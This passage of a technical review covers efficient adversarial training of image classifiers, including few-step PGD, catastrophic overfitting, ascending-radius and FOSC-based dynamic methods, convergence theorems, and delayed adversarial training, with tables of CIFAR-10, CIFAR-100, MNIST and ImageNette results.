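Few-step training compares less well with a shorter run that uses the full attack. Jia and colleagues repeated some of their runs with a cyclic learning rate, which rises and then falls over a short schedule. PGD-10 then took 71 minutes and reached 46.83% accuracy under AutoAttack. Compared with PGD-2 on the long schedule, it took six minutes less and was 2.4 points more robust, but its clean accuracy was six points lower, at 80.12%. PGD-2 might also gain from a better schedule, but the result agrees with what Gowal and colleagues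 found when they halved the number of epochs.

### Two-step training can still lose its robustness

The PGD-2 run of Jia and colleagues was stable, but it used a fairly small network. In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) trained ResNet-18 and the much larger WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with two attack steps at a fixed radius of 8/255. Under GAMA, a strong gradient attack, ResNet-18 was as accurate at the end of training as at its best checkpoint, but WideResNet-34-10 fell from 54.76% at its best checkpoint to 44.87% at the end. They also trained ResNet-18 at larger radii, still testing at 8/255, and fixed-radius two-step training lost more clean and robust accuracy as the training radius grew.

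Addepalli and colleagues attribute the late fall to gradient masking. Unlike in the usual single-step collapse, robust accuracy stayed far above zero and clean accuracy hardly changed. Robust overfitting could also cause a late decline, although their training already tries to limit it by making a small worst-case change to the weights before each update. Whatever the cause, two-step training that is stable on a small network may not be stable on a large one.

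Two explanations of catastrophic overfitting from 2026 may help show how far extra attack steps protect a network. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches, along with a running average of them. Within 100 batches, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights stayed robust. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while PGD-10 robustness fell by 69 to 77%. Minimizing the training loss therefore does little to move the weights back towards robust ones.

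That loss comes from a single-step attack, and a two-step attack might well make it rise along the same line. Pan's measurement of the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are unrelated, suggests this. The cosine dropped from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell, so later gradients already contained information that the first one lacked while the network was still robust. Recomputing the loss along Pan's line with PGD-2 would test this directly, but Pan's experiments follow single-step training and include multi-step training only as a reference for final accuracy.

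Pan also gives a reason to be cautious about three steps. After the collapse, robust accuracy measured with three steps of 2/255 had risen to 86%, while PGD-10 broke the network. If training with the same three-step attack produced weights like these, the problem would not show in the training loss. The attack's steps add up to only 6/255, though, so its failure may be due as much to the small step size as to the number of steps. And a network trained with three steps from the beginning may never reach such weights.

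*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* focuses on single-step training at 16/255, twice the usual radius. It reports that attacks on a collapsed network share a pattern across images of the same class, and that this pattern works like a weak trigger for the correct label. Adding a loss term that discourages the pattern prevented the collapse and raised the final AutoAttack accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with random-start FGSM from 0.00% to 14.76%.

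The same work argues that multi-step training avoids these triggers because a single step restricts the directions of attack. Its evidence is mixed. Images of one class received more uniform predictions under FGSM training than under PGD training, but the attack's changes to those images were less alike under FGSM, which does not suggest a narrower range of directions. The work compares FGSM with PGD in general, so it does not show whether PGD-2 behaves more like one or the other.

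### Raising the radius during training

Addepalli and colleagues' remedy is Ascending Constraint Adversarial Training (ACAT), which uses two attack steps in every epoch but raises the radius linearly from 0 to 8/255 over training. For each image, the attack adds Gaussian noise of magnitude 0.001, then takes two steps of length equal to the current radius, clipping the perturbation to that radius after each step. The steps increase the difference between the network's predictions for the clean and attacked images, as in TRADES, and the weight update penalises that difference alongside the ordinary loss on clean images. The learning rate falls along a cosine curve, so the weights change least when the radius is largest.

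A small radius makes short attacks more accurate. If the radius is halved, the linear part of the change in loss halves too, but the part due to curvature shrinks to a quarter. At a small enough radius, the gradient at the clean image is a good guide to the whole allowed region. The two-pixel example, attacked from the unaltered image, behaves in the same way:

| Radius ε | Highest loss | One step of ε | Two steps of ε/2 | Two steps of ε |
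|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At a radius of 0.25, all three attacks find the maximum. At 0.5, they reach between 60% and 80% of it. At 1, the two long steps cancel out, so they make no progress toward it.

The example keeps the loss fixed, but training changes it as the radius grows. By the time the radius reaches 4/255, the network has learned to resist slightly smaller changes, so its loss should be fairly smooth within that smaller range and can change sharply only in the newly added outer part of the region. Addepalli and colleagues conjecture that if the weights are good at one radius and the loss changes smoothly with the weights, then weights that are better at a slightly larger radius lie close by. A low learning rate and smoothness should help training reach those weights without a sudden shift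 into gradient masking.

They tested part of this reasoning with a single attack step, which is the hardest case. They took a WideResNet-34-10 that ACAT had trained up to a radius of 7.25/255 and continued training it at 7.5/255 with one step. A lower learning rate made training more stable, and so did a larger worst-case change to the weights, which favours smoother solutions. The rising radius therefore explains only part of ACAT's stability.

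The combined method prevented the late fall. WideResNet-34-10 finished at 55.58% accuracy under GAMA, compared with 44.87% at a fixed radius. On ResNet-18, where fixed-radius training was already stable, robust accuracy rose by only 0.37 points, to 50.00%, while clean accuracy rose by 1.8 points, to 82.41%.

Training is faster because two attack steps replace ten. Raising the radius gradually makes that replacement safer but doesn't reduce the number of passes, and two steps take as long at 1/255 as at 8/255. In the timings by Addepalli and colleagues, plain PGD-10 training took 182 seconds per epoch, or about 16.5 seconds per pass. ACAT took 95 seconds, equivalent to nearly six passes, because its loss and its change to the weights need extra computation. The ten-step version of the same method, TRADES with weight perturbation, took 228 seconds.

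With 110 epochs of training, ACAT roughly matched that ten-step version. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.80% with ACAT and 49.67% with ten steps and averaged weights. For WideResNet-34-10, the figures were 55.36% and 55.87%. On CIFAR-100, ACAT was ahead by 0.6 points on both networks. NuAT2, another two-step method, controls the differences between clean and attacked outputs across a whole batch. On CIFAR-10, it did better than ACAT with ResNet-18, at 50.75%, but worse with WideResNet-34-10, at 54.76%.

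Longer training changes the comparison. The hours below are for training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with two GPUs, and equal the time per epoch multiplied by the number of epochs. Both ten-step runs use averaged weights.

| Attack steps | Epochs | Hours | Clean (%) | GAMA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, rising radius | 110 | 2.9 | 82.41 | 50.00 |
| 2, rising radius | 220 | 5.8 | 83.05 | 50.31 |
| 10, fixed radius | 110 | 7.0 | 80.41 | 49.89 |
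| 10, fixed radius | 200 | 12.7 | 81.99 | 51.65 |

Doubling the number of epochs added only 0.31 points with two-step training, whereas 90 more epochs added 1.76 points with ten-step training. In this setup, two steps are the better choice for up to about seven hours of training, but ten steps produce a more robust network with twice that time. Comparing the methods only at 110 epochs would not show this.

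Addepalli and colleagues use the time they save to train on more varied images. Their larger method, DAJAT, trains on three versions of each picture, one with a simple crop and flip and two with stronger changes of colour, contrast or shape, and attacks each version with two steps. An epoch took 219 seconds, slightly less than with the ten-step attack. After 110 epochs, ResNet-18 reached 51.48% accuracy under AutoAttack and 85.99% on clean images, which were 1.8 and 5.6 points higher than for the ten-step network trained for the same number of epochs.

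The extra versions help only if the network keeps separate batch-normalization settings for lightly and heavily altered images. Without separate settings, a variant with three heavily altered versions lost more than eight points of robust accuracy under GAMA. Xie and Yuille saw a similar effect when they mixed clean and attacked images. In longer runs, Addepalli and colleagues also raised the number of steps from two to five, a schedule covered in a later section.

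On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, ACAT reached 56.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, while training with the ten-step attack reached 56.89% with weight averaging and 57.40% without it. So two steps can work on images larger than CIFAR-10's. But ImageNette's ten classes are easy to tell apart, which makes it much less demanding than the full 1,000-class ImageNet. The test also used only ResNet-18, and two-step training at a fixed radius was already stable with that network on CIFAR-10.

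### Carrying perturbations over between epochs

Training normally discards each attack after one weight update and starts the next one from scratch. It can instead store the attack's final change to each image and resume from there in the next epoch. In the two-pixel example, PGD-2 with steps of 0.5 takes the image from (0, 0) to (1, 0), where the loss is 1. If the next epoch starts at (1, 0), two more steps take it to (1, −1), where the loss reaches its maximum of 2. A fresh start would have stopped at (1, 0) again. Over five epochs, a two-step attack can accumulate ten steps this way while running only two per image in each epoch.

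The stored change is useful only while it still fits the image and the network. Weight updates between visits change the loss, so directions that raised it in the last epoch may no longer do so. Random crops and flips are a more immediate problem, because the stored change has to be shifted or flipped along with the image. Because each attack resembles the previous one, the network also trains on less varied attacks than it would with random starts.

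*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) carries changes over differently, by training on the same batch several times in a row. Each backward pass supplies the gradients for both the image and the weights. When Jia and colleagues ran it with eight repeats but kept all 110 epochs, it took 215 minutes and reached 42.17% accuracy under AutoAttack, making it slower and less accurate than PGD-2. The intended version divides the number of epochs by the number of repeats, so it would take much less time.

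FGSM-MEP builds each starting point from a running average of the attacks in earlier epochs, then takes a single step. It also penalises differences between the predictions before and after that step. The 2026 backdoor study tested it on ResNet-18 at 16/255, and all three runs collapsed to 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. In the study's training curves, FGSM-MEP collapsed in epoch 12 and ordinary random-start FGSM in epoch 13, so carrying over past attacks did not delay the collapse at this radius.

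However, the method seems to help once something else prevents the collapse. The study added a penalty on unusually large weights, which kept both methods stable in all three runs. FGSM-MEP then finished at 22.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 15.70% for random-start FGSM, although its clean accuracy was almost ten points lower, at 65.33%. Some of the gain may come from the penalty on differing predictions, which random-start FGSM doesn't use. Resuming a two-step attack should be safer because the second gradient can correct an outdated stored direction, but these runs all used one step, so they can't confirm this.

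### A cost-matched comparison with three steps

A regulariser that takes about as much compute as three attack steps is worth using only if it beats PGD-3. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) compares such a regulariser with PGD-3 on MNIST. The method computes no gradient with respect to the image. It relies on ReLU units, which pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero. While the same units stay active, the network acts as a linear map plus a constant.

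At each layer, the method takes the difference between the values before and after the ReLU and passes it through the remaining layers without their ReLUs. The result is a direction in which the output scores may be sensitive. During training, the method adds a random multiple of this direction to the scores and penalises any change from the network's original prediction.

An epoch took 12.7 seconds. Johnson and Rim fitted the time for PGD training with K steps as 5.4 + 2.65K seconds, which gives 13.4 seconds for three steps. On this small network, an attack step takes only about half as long as an ordinary training pass, so counting passes would overstate how long PGD-3 takes.

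All the defended networks were trained at a relative radius of 0.075, meaning that the Euclidean length of the change to an image was at most 7.5% of the image's own. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack in percent.

| Relative radius in the test | Undefended | No input gradients | PGD-3 | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 99.17 | 99.27 | 99.19 | 99.20 |
| 0.020 | 98.63 | 98.97 | 98.96 | 99.02 |
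| 0.050 | 95.47 | 97.50 | 97.93 | 98.10 |
| 0.075 | 88.40 | 94.94 | 96.15 | 96.64 |
| 0.100 | 71.47 | 88.47 | 92.75 | 93.69 |
| 0.150 | 17.54 | 60.33 | 72.53 | 76.03 |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches PGD-3 up to a radius of 0.020. This is a weak result, because the undefended network already scores 98.63% at that radius, and none of the three defended networks improves on it by more than 0.4 points. PGD-3 is 1.2 points ahead at the training radius and 12 points ahead at twice that radius. Johnson and Rim chose their network from 25 random initialisations by validation accuracy, and they say the small differences need repeating with more seeds. They expect the decline at larger radii, since their directions describe the network only near the clean image. PGD-3, by contrast, recomputes the gradient after the image has moved.

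The same table also compares three attack steps with 40. At the training radius, PGD-3 scores half a point lower than PGD-40 and takes about an eighth of the time. The gap widens to 3.5 points at twice the training radius. It is wider still when the test attack limits the change to each pixel separately, as in most CIFAR-10 work. With a limit of 0.15 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the three-step network scored 38.42% and the 40-step network 47.76%. Neither had trained against that kind of attack.

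## Measuring how well the attack has converged

With a fixed step count, the attack may get closer to the maximum loss on some images than on others. On the two-pixel loss, two half-steps reach half the maximum, while on a linear loss the same two steps would reach the maximum. Deciding when to stop each attack therefore requires a measure of how close it is to converging. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) proposed the first-order stationary condition (FOSC) as this measure and built a training method on it.

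### Definition and closed form

Suppose the attack has changed an image by δ, and let g be the gradient of the loss at the changed image. FOSC is

$$c(\delta) = \max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \langle \delta' - \delta,\; g \rangle, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists of numbers pixel by pixel and adding up the products. If the loss were linear, moving from δ to another allowed change δ′ would raise it by exactly ⟨δ′ − δ, g⟩. FOSC is therefore the largest further rise in the loss within the radius, as estimated from the current gradient. It is never negative, because staying at δ gives zero.

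The maximum is easy to compute. The product splits into ⟨δ′, g⟩ − ⟨δ, g⟩, and only the first term depends on δ′. That term is largest when every pixel of δ′ is at the limit, +ε where the gradient is positive and −ε where it is negative. Each pixel then contributes ε times the absolute value of its gradient, and the sum of those absolute values is the L1 norm of g:

$$c(\delta) = \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle \delta, g\rangle = \sum_i |g_i|\,\big(\varepsilon - \delta_i\,\text{sign}(g_i)\big)$$

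In the last form, each pixel contributes the absolute value of its gradient times the distance it can still move in the direction that increases the loss. This distance is 0 for a pixel already at its limit in that direction and 2ε for a pixel at the opposite limit. FOSC is zero when every pixel either has a zero gradient or cannot move any further in the direction that increases the loss.

PGD already computes g at the current image to take its next step, so FOSC adds only some arithmetic. No step follows the final image, so the attack doesn't compute g there. But the weight update runs a backward pass at that image anyway, and the same pass can return the image gradient if the code is written to compute it.

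### FOSC on the two-pixel loss

The radius in the two-pixel example is 1, so FOSC is the gradient's L1 norm minus ⟨δ, g⟩. The table covers the four half-steps and the point FGSM reaches.

| Position (a, b) | Loss | Gradient | L1 norm | ⟨δ, g⟩ | FOSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), start | 0 | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.375 | (0.25, −0.25) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
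| (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | (1.75, −1) | 2.75 | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | (2.5, −1) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| (1, 1), FGSM | 0 | (−0.5, −1) | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 |

FOSC is correctly highest in the table at the FGSM point, where both pixels are at the wrong limit, and zero at the maximum, but it is misleading in between. The first half-step cuts FOSC from 1.5 to 0.5, so a rule that stopped the attack at 0.5 would stop it there, with a loss of 0.375, less than a fifth of the maximum. The second half-step raises the loss to 1 but doubles FOSC. Two steps after first reaching 0.5, FOSC is 0.5 again, but the loss is now 1.5.

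The early dip comes from a nearby saddle point, (1/3, 2/3), from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Both components of the gradient are zero there, so FOSC is zero even though the loss is only 1/3. FOSC is also zero at the corner (−1, 1), a local maximum with a loss of 1. FOSC therefore measures how close a point is to being stationary, and a stationary point can have a low loss.

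If the loss were concave in the image, FOSC would cap the loss the attack could still gain, because a concave function never rises above its straight-line extrapolation. This bound is why optimisers use the Frank–Wolfe gap, the older measure on which Wang and colleagues modelled FOSC. The two-pixel loss is not concave, and at (0.5, 0.5) the attack could still gain 1.625, more than three times the FOSC of 0.5.

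### Does low FOSC go with strong attacks on real images?

Wang and colleagues trained an 8-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 at a radius of 8/255, attacked the test images the same way, and sorted the attacked images into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. As FOSC approached zero, accuracy fell and average loss rose, both roughly linearly. This compares different images under one attack, so it does not show that reaching a lower FOSC on a given image would make the attack more effective. A second plot comes closer to showing this by tracking 20 randomly chosen images during the attack. Their FOSC fell steadily towards zero while their loss rose and then levelled off, at very different values for different images.

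They value FOSC partly because every image has the same target of zero, whereas nobody knows in advance what loss counts as high for a particular image. The toy example shows a drawback of using this shared target, but attacks may pass a saddle less often in a network with thousands of inputs than in a square with two.

Their two sweeps link FOSC to the robustness of the trained network. In the first, the training attack always took 20 steps, and the step size varied from ε down to ε/8. Step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 gave the most robust networks under every PGD attack in the sweep. Even with the smallest step size, the attack could move a pixel by up to 2.5ε, enough to take it from one limit to the other, so limited reach can't explain the differences. Steps of ε can also fail by jumping back and forth between the limits, as on the two-pixel loss.

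The second sweep fixed the step size at ε/6 and varied the number of steps from 10 to 40. Robustness hardly changed, although the number of passes per visit rose from 11 to 41. Twelve steps of ε/6 are enough to cross the whole allowed range, and steps beyond that added little or no robustness. This agrees with the levelling-off that Liu and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues found.

In both sweeps, networks whose last-epoch training attacks had FOSC values closer to zero were more robust, and networks with similar robustness had similar FOSC values. The loss distributions looked almost the same across all settings, so FOSC was a better guide to robustness than the loss. But the sweeps covered only a few settings of one small network, and the test attacks were PGD attacks like those used in training.

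### A high FOSC as a warning

An attack that ends with a high FOSC has stopped short of a stationary point, so its failure to fool the network is weak evidence of robustness. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, used this to catch gradient masking during training. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 with the TRADES loss, changing only the random seed, and found that some runs went wrong:

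| Run | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Square Attack alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63 | 24.41 | 20.27 | 24.26 |
| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 10.42 | 12.15 |

Anyone choosing by PGD-10 would pick the unstable network, which is only half as robust under AutoAttack. The gradient-free Square Attack accounts for most of the drop. In the unstable run, FOSC rose sharply within an epoch while accuracy under PGD-10 barely changed. Seven of ten seeds produced an unstable network with these settings. Li and colleagues suggest adding Gaussian noise to the inputs whenever FOSC exceeds a threshold.

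This check would miss another type of gradient masking, which Croce and Hein described, where the network is so confident that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. Every term in the formula for FOSC is then zero too, so the attack appears fully converged even before it has changed any pixels.

### Starting with FGSM

Wang and colleagues also followed FOSC through a 120-epoch training run. At epoch 10, the PGD attack ended with much lower FOSC values than at epochs 60 and 100. They took this as a sign that the network was overfitting to strong attacks early on.

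A simpler explanation is that the inner problem is easier at the start of training. *Amata* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2020), a paper on attacks that gain steps during training, plots the loss around an MNIST digit at several epochs. At epoch 1 the surface was so smooth that 2-step and 40-step attacks reached similar losses, but by epoch 8 the 2-step attack reached a much lower loss than the 40-step attack. On a smooth surface with small gradients, any reasonable attack ends with a low FOSC, whether or not the network is overfitting.

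Both readings suggest that a full attack is wasted early in training, and Wang and colleagues tested this. They replaced PGD-10 with FGSM for the first 20 of the 120 epochs and left the rest unchanged. The final network was more robust than one trained with PGD-10 throughout. Attacks later in training also converged better, with more than 35% of FOSC values between 0 and 0.1, compared with less than 30% for PGD-10 throughout. The change reduces the number of passes per image over the full run from 1,320 to 1,140, or by 14%.

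The reason weaker attacks improve the result is less clear than the improvement itself. Wang and colleagues conjecture that very hard examples at the start of training hinder the learning of basic features. Robust overfitting is another possible explanation, since the network might overfit less with 20 fewer epochs of PGD. Comparing the best checkpoints of both runs would help separate the two explanations. The recipe is also risky because FGSM training can collapse within 20 epochs, and PGD would then have to rebuild the lost robustness.

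### Dynamic adversarial training

Switching from FGSM to PGD changes the attack abruptly and for all images at once. Wang and colleagues' method, dynamic adversarial training, makes the change gradual by setting a FOSC threshold that falls during training:

$$c_t = \max\Big(c_{\max} - \frac{t}{T'}\,c_{\max},\; 0\Big)$$

Here t is the epoch, c_max the starting threshold and T′ the epoch at which the threshold reaches zero. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, c_max is 0.5, T′ is 100 and training lasts 120 epochs, so the threshold is 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero for the last 20 epochs.

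Each attack starts from a random point and takes up to ten steps of ε/4. After every step, the method computes FOSC for each image in the batch and freezes the images whose FOSC has fallen below the threshold, while the others keep moving. Early in training, most attacks can therefore stop while they are still weak. In the last epochs, an image has to reach a FOSC of exactly zero to stop early, so nearly all images get the full ten steps. (The printed pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round and would freeze the images that have not converged. Its comment and the text give the rule described here.)

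The table gives results, in percent, for the 8-layer network on CIFAR-10. For comparison, it includes curriculum adversarial training, which increases the number of attack steps as training proceeds. The C&W column gives results under a 30-step PGD attack that uses a loss by Carlini and Wagner.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 throughout | 66.31 | 48.65 | 44.39 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
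| Curriculum | 72.40 | 50.47 | 45.54 | 40.12 | 35.77 |
| Dynamic | 72.17 | 52.81 | 48.06 | 42.40 | 37.26 |

Dynamic training gains almost six points of clean accuracy over PGD-10 training and is more robust under every attack tested. But its lead in robustness shrinks as the attacks get stronger, from 3.7 points under PGD-10 to 2.4 under PGD-20 and 0.9 under C&W. Going from 10 attack steps to 20 lowers each network's accuracy by more than four points, which suggests that the 10-step attack was noticeably weaker than the worst case. AutoAttack might have narrowed the lead further.

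The pattern was the same on a larger network, a WideResNet, where dynamic training reached 63.53% accuracy under FGSM, 48.70% under PGD-20 and 47.27% under C&W. It led the published network of Mądry and colleagues by 7.4 points under FGSM, 2.9 under PGD-20 and half a point under C&W, but its clean accuracy was 2.3 points lower. The choice of checkpoint alone can change accuracy by more than two or three points, so a lead of that size over another group's published network is hard to interpret.

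Wang and colleagues also report transfer attacks, which are built on a separate network. Under transferred PGD-20, dynamic training kept 72.02% accuracy and standard training kept 65.60%. Both figures are within a point of the networks' clean accuracy, so the attacks hardly worked on either network. The gap between the two figures is just the difference in clean accuracy.

When Wang and colleagues lowered the training and test radius towards 2/255, the advantage over standard training tended to shrink. They attributed this to the inner problem being easier to solve in a smaller region.

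### Tuning and training time

The method needs two settings that plain PGD training does not: the starting threshold and the epoch at which it reaches zero. Wang and colleagues suggest basing the starting threshold on the average FOSC of a batch of FGSM examples. No single value can suit all tasks, because FOSC is a sum over pixels and grows with the radius and the size of the gradients. They nevertheless used 0.5 for both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, although the MNIST radius of 0.3 was almost ten times the CIFAR-10 radius. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), which introduced friendly adversarial training, objects that choosing FOSC values for each stage takes domain knowledge. The stopping rule in friendly adversarial training depends only on the network's predictions.

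The FOSC method trained more slowly than PGD-10 in tests by Ye and colleagues, although it ends attacks early and Bai and colleagues list shorter training among the benefits of curriculum methods in general. Ye and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with each method. PGD-10 took 23,108 seconds and the FOSC method took 26,127, or 13% longer. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 47.31% for PGD-10 and 47.75% for the FOSC method. Under their version of the C&W attack, which they configured differently from Wang and colleagues, the FOSC method's accuracy was four points lower. The FOSC method also took longer to reach a robust error of 55%, at 8,385 seconds compared with 6,944 for PGD-10.

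A likely reason is that the attack loop runs until every image in the batch has stopped, or until the tenth step. Images that have stopped are no longer updated, but they still go through the network with the others. Suppose that each image independently has a 95% chance of stopping before the last step. In a batch of 128, all of them would do so only about once in 700 batches. The rest of the time, the loop runs all ten steps, and the FOSC calculations add to the computation. Removing finished images from the batch could let early stopping reduce computation. Even then, checking an image after its last step requires a gradient that isn't used to update the image, which adds a pass unless the weight update reuses it.

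*DAC-LoRA* (Umrajkar, 2025) uses the schedule to try to stabilise training. It fine-tunes CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, by adjusting a small set of added weights on a few examples per class. On Oxford Pets, a set of cat and dog photographs, training one version of the model with a fixed PGD attack left it with 4.80% clean accuracy. With the falling FOSC threshold, clean accuracy was 81.98% and accuracy under PGD was 44.45%. The fixed attack worked better on Caltech101, a set of images of everyday objects, than on Oxford Pets, but the schedule still raised accuracy under PGD from 61.01% to 72.86%. Umrajkar presents this as a proof of concept. The method also penalises differences between the features of clean and attacked images, which may account for part of the gain, and the only test attack was PGD.

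### Convergence theorems for inexact attacks

An attack that stops early gives the weight update a slightly wrong gradient, because the image is not the worst case. Wang and colleagues proved a bound on how much harm this can do. Let R(θ) be the average worst-case loss over the training images. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The gradients change at a limited rate as the weights or the image change. In particular, the gradient for the weights changes by at most L_θx times the distance the image moves.
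- The loss is strongly concave in the image throughout the allowed region. It curves downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least μ.
- The noise from using batches in place of the whole training set has a variance of at most σ².

Suppose that every attack ends with a FOSC of at most κ. (Wang and colleagues write δ for this tolerance, which here already means the change to the image.) With a suitable learning rate, after T weight updates,

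$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla R(\theta_t)\|_2^2 \;\le\; 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\beta\Delta}{T}} \;+\; \frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\,\kappa}{\mu}$$

Δ is how far R is above its minimum at the start of training, and β is a constant that depends on μ and the rates in the first assumption. The first term halves whenever the number of updates, T, quadruples. The second term is the error floor left by inexact attacks. It does not depend on T, and only a smaller κ can lower it.

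Under strong concavity, an attacked image with a FOSC of at most κ lies within √(κ/μ) of the true worst case. The error in the weight gradient is then at most L_θx√(κ/μ), and squaring this bound gives the floor up to a factor of 2.

Ye and colleagues prove a nearly identical bound for *Amata*, in which the number of attack steps grows over training. Under the same assumptions, their error floor is 5L_θx²d², but they define the distance d (also written δ) in two ways. In the main text, it is the largest distance between the attacked image and the original. In the appendix, it is the distance between the attacked image and the true worst case, and the proof uses this definition. The main text's definition can't be right, because training without any attack would then have a distance of zero and no error floor. With the appendix's definition, the two floors agree up to a constant, since d² is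 at most κ/μ under strong concavity. FOSC is more practical because it can be measured during training, whereas finding d would require knowing the worst case.

Both theorems rely on strong concavity, which is their weak point. It implies that each image has a single worst case that all well-converged attacks should approach, but Mądry and colleagues found that attacks from different random starts ended far apart. The assumption is false for ReLU networks with the usual cross-entropy loss. Wherever the same units stay active, the output scores are linear in the image and cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so the loss is convex and cannot be strongly concave. Wang and colleagues defend the assumption through a link to distributionally robust optimisation, a related problem, but they also describe the inner problem as nonconcave in general. Theory for the nonconcave case is still limited,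 and *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex nonconcave minimax problems* (2026) describes it as less explored than the easier cases.

Even if the assumptions held, the theorem would not support starting with weak attacks. Repeating the proof with a tolerance that changes over time replaces κ with its average, so the bound's floor is lowest when attacks converge fully in every epoch. The evidence for weak early attacks is purely experimental. The bound is also limited to the size of a gradient on the training set. A small gradient means that training has nearly settled, possibly at a high loss. It does not indicate robustness on new images, which robust overfitting can reduce while training settles.

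*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) avoids the concavity assumption by making the network extremely wide. A very wide network is almost linear in its weights near their random starting values, though it remains nonlinear in the image. The main theorem covers ReLU networks of any depth and an arbitrary attack. It shows that when training keeps the weights within a fixed region around their starting values, the loss under the training attack at some point comes within ξ of the lowest worst-case loss available in that region.

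The required widths are far from practical. For a network with H layers, the width grows as H¹⁶/ξ⁷, so halving ξ multiplies it by 128. For two-layer networks with a smooth activation function, it grows only as 1/ξ², and the weights need not be kept within a fixed region. For these networks, Gao and colleagues also show that a network with a worst-case training loss close to zero exists near the starting weights, provided that a related kernel method can fit the attacked data. Adversarial training then brings the loss under the attack used in training close to zero. Gao and colleagues describe the existence result as qualitative because the width it needs can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

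The guarantee covers only the attack used in training. It holds for PGD-10 and for FGSM, and also for an "attack" that leaves every image unchanged, in which case it describes ordinary training. A network can satisfy it even after catastrophic overfitting. Gao and colleagues note that a stronger training attack strengthens the guarantee, and they leave open whether it can extend to attacks the network did not train on.

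## Adding attack steps as training proceeds

Experiments, though no theorem, favour weak attacks at the start of training. Several methods build on this with a schedule that sets the number of attack steps epoch by epoch, the same for every image. The case for such a schedule rests on three premises:

1. The weights change fast early in training, so a precise attack on them soon goes out of date and the computation spent on it is wasted.
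2. Training on weak attacks at that stage does no lasting harm.
3. Attacks near the end of training must be strong, because the network keeps the weights it has then.

### Do early attacks go to waste?

Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, tested whether attacks generated early in training still fool the final network. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 for 155 epochs, then attacked the test images using the weights from earlier epochs and ran the final network on the attacked images. It classified those from early epochs about as accurately as clean images. Most of the increase in attack strength came around epoch 100, when the learning rate drops and the weights begin to stabilize.

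Early attacks become weaker against later versions of the network, but that alone doesn't make them useless for training. An attack built on one network is usually weaker against another, even when both are fully trained. In a separate test by Gupta and colleagues, a robust network kept 69.4% accuracy under attacks built on an independently trained robust copy, and 49.7% under attacks built on itself. The final network may also resist the early attacks partly because it once trained on similar ones. Retraining without the early attacks would test whether they contribute to robustness.

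Gupta and colleagues trained on clean images up to a certain epoch, then switched to PGD-10 images. Robust accuracy stayed near zero until the switch, then rose much faster than it does when PGD-10 training starts from scratch. Switching before the learning rate dropped produced a better final network than training with PGD-10 throughout, but switching after the drop produced a worse one, on both clean and attacked images. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the low learning rate, which they say keeps the weights from adapting to the new images. If so, weak early training does lasting harm unless the weights can still change substantially afterwards.

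### Starting with clean images

The resulting method, delayed adversarial training, uses a simple two-stage schedule, training first with no attack steps and then with the full number. It switches when the loss on clean training images levels off, defined as the first epoch whose loss is within D% of the average over the previous W epochs. Gupta and colleagues chose D and W by experiment, so the rule still needs tuning.

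The robust accuracies below are for the same attack as in training, PGD-40 on MNIST and PGD-10 elsewhere.

| Data and network | Hours, attack throughout | Hours, delayed | Robust (%), attack throughout | Robust (%), delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 14.7 | 7.8 | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 41.0 | 41.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 37.0 | 40.4 |
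| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| MNIST, two-layer network | 2.2 | 1.9 | 91.4 | 91.9 |

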